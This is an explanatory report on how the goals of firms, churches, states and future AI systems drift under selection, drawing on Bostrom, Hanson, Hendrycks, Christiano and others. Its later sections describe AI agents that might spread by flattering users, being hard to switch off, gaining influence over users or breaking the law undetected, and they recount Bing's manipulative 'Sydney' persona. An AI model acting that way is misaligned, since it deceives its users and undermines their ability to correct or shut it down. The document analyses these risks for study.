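# Value drift in long-lived groups, and whether stable goals survive competition

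## What value drift is and how selection acts on it

Value drift is change over time in the goals that a group or lineage actually pursues, whatever the cause. This report covers groups that outlive their members, including firms, churches, states, family lines and, in some forecasts, populations of copied minds. They all depend on successors, meaning whoever or whatever carries the group's power forward, such as a child, a recruit, a new leader or a copy. Successors may not want quite what their predecessors wanted. Even if every group passes on its goals perfectly, the mix of goals in the world can change, because groups with some goals grow faster than groups with others.

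Value drift can mean any change in values or, much more narrowly, a person's becoming less motivated to do altruistic things. A student's forum question, *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, mentions both definitions. The broad definition is the useful one for groups, and it doesn't imply that the change is good or bad. A church that stops persecuting heretics has drifted, and so has a charity that starts to exist for the comfort of its directors.

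In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to worry more about changes to a mind's goals than about damage to its memories, beliefs or abilities. More experience and thought may repair that damage, he argues, but someone whose deep values have changed will not want to change them back. The same seems true of a group, perhaps more so, because the members who remember the old goals eventually die or leave.

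### What a group pursues, and what it means to last

Mission statements are a poor guide to a group's values. Researchers distinguish an organisation's official goals, the outcomes it says it is trying to achieve, from its operative goals, which *Goals, Strategies & Effectiveness*, a set of UNC sociology course notes, defines as the ends it seeks through its actual operating procedures. Kerr (1975), in a paper on systems that reward the wrong behaviour, observed that official goals offend almost nobody because they leave out the hard part. "All Americans are entitled to health care" is easy to agree with until someone specifies where the money will come from. From here on, a group's "values" means its operative goals, the ends it pursues through its budgets, promotions and refusals.

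A claim that a group has drifted still has to specify the group's goal and how broadly to describe it. The American National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis began as a charity against polio and later turned to a variety of other diseases. Its goal changed if we describe it as a polio charity, but only its means changed if we describe it as a charity for medical research. A cynic who thought it existed to keep its executives in prestigious posts would also say that only the means had changed.

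"Lasting" is ambiguous too. A group may survive, keep its share of resources, or keep its goals, and it can do some of these without the others. The British East India Company survived for a long time and grew enormously while its business shifted from trade and transport to political domination. A monastic order, by contrast, might keep its rule and its thousand monks while the surrounding population grows tenfold. It would survive with its goals intact, but its share of the population would fall by nine tenths.

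### Four ways for goals to change

Selection changes the mix of goals in a population because holders of some goals survive, grow or attract imitators more than others do. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, give the example of religious groups with different teachings on fertility, some of which grow faster than others. A country's religious make-up can therefore change without anyone changing their beliefs.

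Neutral drift is change through chance alone. Lansing and Cox (2011), in *The Domain of the Replicators*, explain it with a bag of marbles, each a different colour. Someone draws two at random, throws one away, duplicates the other and puts the pair back. If this is repeated, the bag ends up all one colour, though no colour had any advantage. The expected number of draws is 81 for ten marbles and 9,801 for a hundred, so small populations become uniform sooner. A similar process could occur in a federation of ten small charities if, now and then, one closed through bad luck and an offshoot of another took its place. Eventually all ten would descend from a single charity and share its goals, even though those goals had not helped it survive.

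Values can also change as they are passed on, when successors differ systematically from the people they replace. This is called transmission bias. Suppose that as volunteers leave an aid charity, professional managers replace them, each slightly keener on measurable results than the last. The charity moves steadily toward measurable results even if it has no rivals.

Finally, a group can revise its goals deliberately, as the polio foundation did when its leaders chose to take on new diseases. Deliberate revision is not always clearly distinct from selection. A firm that adopts a successful rival's priorities changes its goals on purpose, but those priorities spread across the industry because they succeed.

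The word "drift" is confusing here because it is used in three ways. Value drift covers change from all four causes, neutral drift covers only change from chance, and Hanson's "cultural drift" means cultural change that selection no longer constrains. Even within biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, biologists seem to agree that drift is a chance element in evolution but disagree about nearly everything else, including what drift is.

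### When selection applies

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. These conditions don't require genes. Lewontin noted that inheritance could be cultural, and that the units could be whole populations instead of individuals. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat undergo selection if one divides faster. So selection can act on groups' goals even if the groups never fight or meet. Lewontin was much less sure how often selection actually acts on units other than the individual. He found almost no direct evidence of it, and thought it remarkable that biologists accepted the idea so widely.

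Later philosophers kept the core, which *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes as a combination of variation, heredity and fitness differences, but they found gaps in the short formulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports one gap, identified by Samir Okasha, that matters for organisations. Some strict congregations might recruit heavily among people who do not take the creed seriously, while other strict congregations keep the creed intact and recruit hardly anyone. Even if strictness is correlated with growth and strict congregations tend to have strict successors, strictness may not spread. For strictness to spread, the congregations that gain many successors must be the ones whose successors are also strict.

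Selection can work with less accurate inheritance than one might expect. McElreath and Henrich model a population in which each learner takes the average of two cultural parents and makes some errors. If V is the variance in behaviour before learning and ε is the variance of the errors, the variance afterwards is ½(V + ε). Averaging shrinks the differences between people, errors restore them, and the population settles where V = ε. Copying errors therefore maintain the variation that selection acts on. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) similarly argues that even when developers train an AI system from scratch, they reuse earlier architectures, datasets and training environments, so some resemblance carries over without exact copying.

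A generation here means one round of passing on goals. In a family, that is the step from parents to children, about 25 to 30 years. In a church, it is the step from one group of believers to those they raise or convert, and conversion can make it much shorter than a human generation. Within a firm, goals pass from one cohort of staff and leaders to the next, perhaps every few years, whereas the pace of selection among firms depends on how quickly firms are founded, grow and fail. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and he expects that several generations of future AI systems could fit into minutes.

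### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Let z be a number attached to each group, say its degree of caution from 0 to 1. Let w be the group's relative success: the share of the next generation that its successors make up, divided by its own share now. Let Δz be the difference between the successors' average caution and the group's own. Then the change in average caution across the population, Δz̄, is

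Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the selection term. It is positive if more cautious groups tend to gain share, negative if they tend to lose it, and zero if caution and success are unrelated. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average change in caution between groups and their successors, weighted by the groups' success.

Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, gives an example with apples. A grocer has three, of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. A shopper picks the best, so selection contributes +0.4. But her rough handling has lowered the quality of every apple by 0.05, so the transmission term is −0.05 and the total change is +0.35. Some goals, such as serving God and making money, do not lie on a scale. For these cases, Mann derives a version of the equation that tracks the shares of different types instead of an average.

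In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because DNA is copied faithfully and mutations have no preferred direction. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that it is rarely close to zero in culture, because people forget, simplify and have purposes of their own. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner taking songs from five singers of the previous generation. In one run, simpler songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In a third, complex songs had prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners simplified them by more than enough to cancel that advantage. Songs became simpler in all three runs, and the three curves look almost identical. Similarly, a sector of organisations could grow steadily less cautious even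 while donors favour its most cautious members, and an observer could not tell why from the trend alone.

McElreath and Henrich would still say that selection can affect culture. They cite a model by Henrich and the anthropologist Robert Boyd in which strong mental biases pull learners towards a few favoured versions of an idea. If there are several such versions, even weak selection eventually determines which one prevails.

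Nettle calls the Price equation a tautology because it restates a change that has already happened and predicts nothing about the next generation. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, add that its terms measure causes only under further causal assumptions. In a small population, chance alone will move the covariance away from zero in any given generation, so one generation's covariance cannot distinguish selection from neutral drift. Lansing and Cox recommend inferring selection only when the data depart from what chance would produce. Twentieth-century American baby names do not, even though every parent chose a name on purpose. The equation also has no separate term for deliberate revision. Its transmission term combines a group's intentional changes to its goals with errors in passing them on. This is a drawback if, as Lewens (2024)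 maintains in *Cultural Selection*, human agency is important to how cultures adapt.

### Three worked illustrations

The numbers below are invented. They show how slowly or quickly these forces act when nothing else interferes.

Selection alone can turn a large majority into a small minority. Suppose cautious groups outnumber their rivals 9 to 1, and the rivals grow 2% faster per generation. The ratio of cautious groups to rivals after t generations is 9 ÷ 1.02ᵗ, which reaches 1 to 1 after about 111 generations and 1 to 9 after about 222. The cautious groups may be growing in number the whole time. The reversal takes about 5,500 years if a generation lasts 25 years, or about 222 years if the 2% is a yearly difference.

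Real differences may be far larger than 2% where groups can copy each other. Hybrid corn yielded about 20% more than older varieties, and nearly all Iowa farmers adopted it between 1928 and 1941. McElreath and Henrich found that a simple model of farmers imitating better-paid neighbours needed an advantage of 50% to match that speed, and even then the model did not fit the shape of the adoption curve well.

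Illustration (b) includes only conversion. All groups grow equally fast, but each generation 1% of the cautious groups convert to their rivals' goals and none return. The fraction still cautious after t generations is 0.99ᵗ, which falls to one half after about 69 generations. If cautious groups began with 90% of the population, they have 45% at that point, compared with about 70% under the growth gap in (a). By generation 222, both processes have reduced their share to roughly 10%. A conversion rate that looks trivial in any one generation can therefore eventually reduce the cautious share as much as a constant growth disadvantage does, with more of the decline coming early.

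Illustration (c) shows how a goal can persist despite selection against it when conversion balances selection. A type of group has a 5% disadvantage in growth, and each generation 0.1% of all other groups convert to it. When the type is rare, selection removes about 5% of its share per generation, while conversion adds about 0.1% of the whole population. These cancel when the share is 0.001 ÷ 0.05, or 2%. The share grows when it is below that level and shrinks when it is above, so the type neither dies out nor spreads. At a conversion rate of 1%, the balance is at 20%. If the conversion rate exceeds the growth disadvantage, the less successful type takes over the population.

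### Five views of the long run

People who have thought about the distant future disagree about which of these forces will dominate. One view is that competition eventually removes every goal and rule that does not serve growth, and Hendrycks argues a version of this about AI. Others reply that agents who look far enough ahead can copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain resources, and so compete without giving up their values. A more optimistic view is that competition itself favours cooperative values because those who hold them do better. Hanson fears too little competition. In *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he describes societies that change their most fundamental values with little of the caution they apply elsewhere, and he expects change that selection no longer checks to lead mostly to decline. Others think technology might hold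 some set of values in place for an extremely long time, in particular through minds whose goals could be copied exactly.

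## The case that competition removes whatever does not serve growth

Leisure, art and caution all use time or resources that could go into growth. If some groups do without them and competition goes on for long enough, those groups should end up with nearly everything. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) works through this worry for a future in which minds run on computers. He claims only that such an outcome is possible, and sees no strong reason to believe either that competition leads there by default or that it doesn't.

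Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably keep leading somewhere good because it has produced ever more complex, conscious and knowledgeable life. He replies that this progress may have been luck, and that we could not tell from our own history. If life had died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, before any observers evolved there, observers on the remaining planets would still all look back on an unbroken record of success, as we do. Even if progress was nearly inevitable until now, the conditions behind it may end, and most of the paper is about how that could happen.

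### Two bad futures

Both of Bostrom's scenarios involve uploads, which are software copies of human minds made by scanning brains in fine detail. In the first, engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload finds that renting arithmetic from a specialist is cheaper than keeping its own. Later it does the same with language, and eventually with decisions about its own life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, which adds to the pressure to conform. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient, and over time the others displace them. The result could be a rich, intricate economy in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom is troubled that nobody would be left to enjoy the wealth. He doesn't mind the loss of biological bodies, since he thinks it makes no basic moral difference whether a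 mind runs on neurons or silicon.

This scenario depends on a guess about efficiency. A language module may work well only with the executive module it developed alongside, and the most productive unit might then still look much like a human mind. Bostrom grants this possibility, but human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with other brains. The scenario also depends on the specialised modules lacking consciousness, and there is no agreed way to test that.

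In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People joke, dance, play and fall in love because these tendencies were adaptive for their ancestors, but the tendencies may not be adaptive in future. If the fittest worker is one who works without pause to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", anyone who stops to play will be at a disadvantage.

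### Why present comfort may not last

People today have much leisure, and competition has not taken it away. Bostrom thinks this is because human preferences are out of evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that they suit an earlier environment and selection has not caught up. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would come to want children for their own sake, or to dislike birth control. Culture might change faster than genes. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, averaged nine children per woman, and Bostrom (2009) notes that they have kept growing even though many members leave.

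High incomes depend on the same disequilibrium, because income per person rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult, whereas a human child takes nine months to be born and many years to mature. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single upload would become about a billion in 30 days. Even expanding into space at the speed of light would not keep up, because resources would grow only polynomially while the population grew exponentially. Unless someone limited copying, average income would fall towards subsistence, and a welfare programme that promised every copy a minimum income would go bankrupt.

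Short generations also speed up selection. If a generation lasts a week, the 2% growth gap in the earlier illustration would take the faster-growing group from 10% of the population to 90% in a little over four years.

One hope is that play and art would survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail is useless except as proof that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and people may dance and write poetry partly for similar reasons. Bostrom can't rule this out, but he doubts it. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would have even less use for display. Some displays are also not worth preserving, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth.

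### What a free market would leave unprotected

Bostrom calls minds that keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic agents". They could lose to their rivals in two ways. They might go extinct because the rivals gradually obtain everything they own. Or their numbers might hold steady indefinitely while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards nothing, as with the monastic order and its thousand monks. Bostrom considers even the second outcome a disaster, because the rivals would consume resources that could have supported good lives. This is a value judgement, and someone who cares whether the monks survive but not how much of the universe they occupy could reject it.

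A defender of free markets might say that no special protection is needed. People who value leisure already pay for it, and eudaemonic agents could invest some of their wealth and enjoy the rest. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough:

- Property rights may fail. More productive rivals might seize the eudaemonic agents' assets in a coup, or influence governments to pass laws in their own favour. Nobody yet owns the resources of space, so even perfect enforcement of existing rights would leave those to whoever arrived first.
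- The eudaemonic agents' own values may drift. If some of them, or some of their offspring, lose interest in anything but growth, an equal number must convert in the other direction to keep the balance. Even a small one-way loss adds up, as the earlier conversion example showed.
- The long-term survival of such minds may be a public good. A million people might all want happy minds to exist in the distant future, but each can see that one contribution makes almost no difference, and so each spends the money on something else.

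None of this shows that eudaemonic agents would die out, and Bostrom himself questions that inference. Ecologists expect the less efficient of two organisms in the same niche to disappear, but advanced agents, unlike plants, might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents could then negotiate a place in the winning alliance and remain safe afterwards. He thinks this route to peace would be risky and use a lot of resources, and that a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making power, could reach peace more directly.

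Robin Hanson made the point less hesitantly in a mailing-list message, writing that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe, and that "the only natural preferences are those that result in the 'most' progeny" (Hanson, 2003).

### A race for empty space

Five years before that message, Hanson had modelled how competition would affect colonists at the edge of an expanding civilisation. In Hanson (1998), *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, colonists travel in "seeds" between "oases" such as stars. The first seed to land at an oasis owns it, since Hanson thinks property rights in places nobody has reached would be hard to enforce. The new colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that distant colonies act independently, and that the process has gone on for a long time, but not that colonists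 love speed.

The number of surviving seeds that each colony can expect to deliver to the next set of oases is

G = R(T − x/v) ÷ (C × A)

Here x is the distance between one landing and the next, T is the time between them, and v is the speed of a seed in flight. A colony therefore has T − x/v to grow before it launches. R is the resources it has by then, after subtracting the fixed amount needed for a launching facility. C is the resources needed for one seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for an average of one to survive the journey. The frontier moves at speed x/T.

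Suppose G is 2 at the frontier. Some colonies could then launch earlier or aim further, accept heavier losses, and still keep up their numbers while pulling ahead. Their descendants become the new frontier. This can repeat until G falls to 1, when going any faster would make the leading colonists die out. So at the front all the surplus goes into speed, and on average only one of the seeds that leave each oasis founds a new colony. Colonists who preferred to stay and build something lasting may well exist, but they are no longer at the front.

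Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He expects few colonists to remain behind the front, and those few to hurry after it if they keep their ancestors' preferences. When Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether the interior might escape the pressure for speed, Hanson replied in 1998 that he doubted it would stay untouched for long, but that someone would have to work out a model to see. He acknowledges in the paper that he says little about slower waves of colonists with different preferences, or about property rights and other coordination among colonies.

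In a later popular version of the argument, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) is more explicit about its scope. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants. He expects leading-edge colonists to have few luxuries but thinks they could still find value and happiness in their lives, so his frontier is not necessarily as bleak as either of Bostrom's worlds. A strong central government could prevent the race by keeping all the colonists' personalities similar. It would have to act early, because its threats and rewards lose their force once enough independent colonists are far away and moving fast.

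*Space races*, a paper on rapid settlement of the universe, points to another of Hanson's assumptions, that colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act. Settlement by long-range voyages would involve few generations, and competition within the civilisation might then produce different strategies. Hanson's later version assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in one trip. If that is wrong, the values of the people who launch the first long-range seeds could matter far more than the values a long race would favour.

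### Giving up values to keep pace

In Bostrom's and Hanson's scenarios, agents whose values put them at a competitive disadvantage mostly give way to other agents. Competition can also change what existing agents do. Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) discusses "multipolar traps", in which competition for one thing gives everyone an opportunity to sacrifice something else they value. According to *Notes on Moloch*, a reader's summary, everyone makes the sacrifice to get ahead but ends up in the same relative position and worse off. Alexander's examples include arms races, the Malthusian trap, and governments that lower taxes to attract business.

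Imagine two towns that each cut taxes to lure a factory from the other. Both close their libraries to pay for the cuts, and the factories stay where they are. The councillors still want libraries, but the towns no longer fund them, so their values have drifted in the sense used here, and this can happen within a generation. Bostrom expects that states foreseeing defeat would similarly cut back on their eudaemonic activities before any rival overran them. This kind of drift may be easier to reverse than replacement, since the councillors would reopen the libraries if both towns could agree to stop competing on taxes.

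Alexander puts his hope in a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to optimise for human values. He briefly considers authoritarian rule as a way out, but thinks such a society would probably lose to foreign rivals that lack its constraints. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, calls him too pessimistic, arguing that he seems to treat people as 100% selfish and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. That much unselfishness may well be enough to get two towns out of a trap, but over many generations it would itself have to survive selection. If it puts people at any disadvantage, it faces the same pressure as Bostrom's hobbies.

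### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks applies the argument to AI and reaches a stronger conclusion than Bostrom's. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If so, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet Lewontin's conditions easily. Successive systems already resemble each other, agents will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them, and some agents will spread more than others. In one of his hypothetical stories, companies give their agents goals along with limits such as "don't break the law", and a less responsible company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything the law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when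 that helps, so it tends to do better and other companies copy it. He thinks an agent might also spread by only appearing useful, by being inconvenient to switch off, or by gaining influence over the people who use it.

His historical evidence is that AI developers have already traded control for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, became far stronger than Deep Blue and could learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not anticipated. This is good evidence that competition can erode transparency when less transparent systems perform better, but weaker evidence that it favours agents that work against their users.

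Part of the difficulty is the word "selfish", which Hendrycks uses for behaviour that spreads an agent's information, often at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, even includes AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Competition plausibly favours selfishness defined this broadly. Hendrycks also describes selfish agents as having no motivation to cooperate with humans, but that doesn't follow from the definition. For example, a translation program can put translators out of work while doing exactly what its users ask.

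### Are products selected like organisms?

AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so selection can act on them, but the conditions don't determine which traits it will favour. Hendrycks uses lions to show how selection can favour violence. A male who kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so he leaves more cubs of his own, and no one has to approve of the result. Most software spreads because somebody chooses to use it, so a closer comparison, at least for now, is dog breeding, where a breeder can select against biting.

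However, breeders can select only for traits they can see. Hendrycks points out that people who reward an AI for telling the truth are rewarding it for saying what they themselves believe is true. A system may therefore do well by flattering its users or leaving out inconvenient facts. So human choice protects people much less from harmful traits they don't notice than from those they notice and dislike.

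His own example of evolution outside biology, the web browser, supports both sides. Microsoft made Internet Explorer necessary for some websites and stopped users from removing it, which is roughly what he fears from AI systems that are hard to switch off. This helped for a time, but the browser became slow, unreliable and insecure, and users left. Being hard to remove did not save it, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Organisms cannot adopt a rival's successful design wholesale as Microsoft did, so designed products may adapt to competition much faster.

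Redesign, which the Price equation counts as transmission, can also counteract selection. Suppose customers' choices lower the average caution of AI systems by 0.02 per generation, while developers add 0.03 when they build the next generation. Caution then rises by 0.01 per generation, even though customers favour less cautious systems. But developers compete too, and a company that loses customers because its systems are cautious has a reason to stop adding caution.

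*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a small case in which developers did push back. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make even other companies' models behave similarly. The pattern spread easily, but companies now usually modify their public models to prevent it. They could do this because they had noticed Sydney and still controlled the next version.

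Hendrycks worries most about a time when people no longer have that control. If AI systems build and choose their successors, a trait that helps a system get copied can spread whether or not anyone wants it. His comparison with organisms is weak for products that people choose and can replace, but it would fit these systems much better.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues' concern is with the economy, culture and states, and it doesn't depend on AI systems being selfish or seeking power. They think all three serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. All three also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly without failing. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes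 up about 70%. Companies have to please consumers, and consumers have money mainly because companies need workers.

If AI does people's work more cheaply, companies and states depend less on people. Companies that insist on close human supervision may lose to companies that don't, and states that rely on human soldiers and officials may fall behind states that automate. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. It might keep its constitution and official goals while the goals it acts on drift away from its citizens' welfare.

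The same could happen to culture. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out along with them, which limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. If AI systems can hold and spread ideas without human help, that limit may disappear.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that resemble Bostrom's two senses of losing. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but control a shrinking share of the economy and make few of its important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Redistribution might prevent the second outcome, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income at a time when it no longer needed their taxes.

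The closest real example Kulveit and colleagues give is the rentier state, which lives largely on oil or similar revenues and can become less responsive to its people because it doesn't need their taxes. The example illustrates the mechanism but can't show how far it goes, because no one has yet seen a state that doesn't need people at all. Even totalitarian states, they note, need people to staff their security forces.

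*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI companies currently rely on the same economies and governments that these accounts expect to stop serving human needs. If mass unemployment caused a financial collapse or a revolt, AI development might stall while institutions still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist automation to lose out to those who don't, but a breakdown that stopped everyone at once would remove that advantage.

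## The case that far-sighted agents can compete and keep their values

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents fall behind because they spend time on their hobbies while their rivals work. They could put the hobbies off, work as hard as anyone until the competition is over, and then enjoy what they have won. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed this argument in a 2013 blog post, *Why might the future be good?*, and concluded that competitive selection need not erode good values.

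### Selection for patience

Christiano observes that people who care about the distant future have much the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they want the future to contain. Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and a man wants to fill it with copies of himself. She will put off making people happy and first expand as he does, or join with others to stop him, so that she still has a good share of the resources to use later. If both grow equally fast, success is unrelated to final goals, and the selection term in the Price equation is zero.

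People who care mostly about the near future lose ground to more patient people. Suppose two heirs receive equal fortunes that earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a fifth of the return. After a century the first fortune has grown about 132-fold and the second about 50-fold. Economists have proved versions of this result, though only under particular conditions. Christiano writes that "what natural selection selects for is patience." He expects a similar effect in families, where people who care about the future may have more children, and in politics, where they will care more about what government looks like in a hundred years than about winning today.

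A patient miser gains as much from this as a patient philanthropist, so the argument needs another step to justify optimism. Christiano thinks people are unusually fair-minded about the distant future, in that few want their own family or nation to have a large fraction of civilisation's resources, and most would like their values to improve with reflection. He guesses that a compromise among humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps 10 times worse than his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. He admits that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

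### Why history looks different

If selection favours patience, it is odd that patient altruists didn't take over long ago. Christiano gives two reasons.

Animals, including people, plan only a short way ahead. A rabbit can't work out that descendants would help it reach a distant goal and breed for that reason, so selection could only favour rabbits with immediate drives that happened to lead to more rabbits. Organisations seem to have a similar problem. A company that values expansion for its own sake expands aggressively, whereas an organisation with some other purpose has trouble expanding as a means to that purpose without compromising it.

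The other reason is that reproduction copies values badly. Parents can't choose what their children will care about. A foundation that wants to last for generations can extend its influence only by hiring, and Christiano expects each new cohort of staff to pull it back toward the values of the available hires, which is a case of transmission bias. Patience is a value too, and if patient people can't reliably produce patient successors, selection can't build it up over the generations.

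Christiano thinks machine intelligence could remove both obstacles, because people could build systems that plan very far ahead and could choose those systems' values directly. His optimism is therefore mostly about future agents. Because of the same two obstacles, we shouldn't expect patience to have protected the goals of churches, firms and states so far.

### Patient fanatics

Some of the people who care most about the distant future have terrible plans for it. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, makes this objection to Christiano and gives religious fundamentalists, Nazis and Maoists as examples. He models the growth of each group with the replicator equation,

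dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

where x is the group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate for everyone. A group gains share whenever it spreads faster than average.

In Crawford's model with only two groups, patient altruists come to outnumber people who care about the short term, as Christiano would hope. The altruists start at 1% of the population with a growth rate of 1.5, against 1 for the short-term group, and reach 10% within five years and 60% within ten. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who start at 0.2% with a growth rate of 1.8. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then declines, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

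Crawford chose these rates for illustration, and he thinks it rather implausible that any one fanatical group would outgrow the altruists permanently. In another example, the altruists grow at a steady rate of 1.5, while several fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 and drop to 0.8 the rest of the time. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but the altruists eventually outnumber them all. So fanaticism that rises in a crisis and then fades may not matter much in the long run. But nobody knows what the rates will be centuries from now, and Crawford mainly concludes that we shouldn't be confident either way.

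Crawford also doubts that patient people will have more influence than impatient ones. Someone who takes the distant future seriously, and knows how hard it is to predict, may hesitate before doing anything drastic or irreversible. Someone with short-term goals has less reason to hesitate and may reshape institutions for centuries by accident. His example is Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement. This seems right about people today, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the two heirs, since the cautious heir can keep reinvesting without doing anything drastic.

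### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) returned to the idea six years later with AI in mind. The assumption is roughly that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage in competition, because they can copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain resources. The standard illustration is a contest between someone who wants to create happiness and an AI that wants to make paperclips. Both build factories, bargain and fight in the same way. They differ only at the end, when one uses the resources for happiness and the other for paperclips.

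The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark on the board never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that was certain to win. The first player could put a mark anywhere, then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The argument about the future uses similar reasoning, but it isn't a proof, because rival civilisations, unlike the two players, may not have the same moves or want the same thing.

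In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people might not understand a subtle strategy devised by an AI with other goals well enough to copy it. AI systems that defer to their users' short-term wishes will also repeat their users' mistakes. Christiano replied that the wishes he had in mind were less like "start a car company" and more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An AI could serve such a wish with strategies its user would never have thought of. But Christiano agreed that people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed a good idea at the time.

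Christiano and Dai also disagreed about what follows if AI systems care more about the distant future than people do. Christiano thought this might give the AI systems a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai answered that a one-time advantage could still make us lose much of the universe's potential value. Both can be right, since losing half of that value once would be a disaster even if nothing more were lost afterwards.

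### What it costs to carry values into space

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman tried to estimate how large a disadvantage good values would be in the kind of race for empty space that Hanson modelled. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could travel at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies available and only then start producing happy lives.

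Both civilisations would send self-replicating probes, which need engines, fuel, factories and an AI with an enormous store of astronomical and technical data. Shulman estimated that the extra instructions for what to do at the end might add one part in a billion to that data. The data would be a small part of the probe's mass, so the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind and, at close to the speed of light, arrive about four days late. Differences in the spacing of stars, or a few meteorite impacts, would matter far more.

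A speed penalty of one part in a trillion would not decide the race between the two civilisations, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Shulman put the limit at a small number of billions of light-years. If the civilisations began ten light-years apart, their probes would have to travel ten trillion light-years before the penalty opened a gap as large as the one they started with. Without a limit, even a tiny penalty would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would get ahead of the slower ones, surround them and take everything beyond.

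He thought the Eudaimonians' values could also survive the trip. Computers can compare redundant copies of their data and correct errors, which makes accidental change far rarer than mutation in living things. This deals with the second of Christiano's historical obstacles, at least for probes that only follow instructions.

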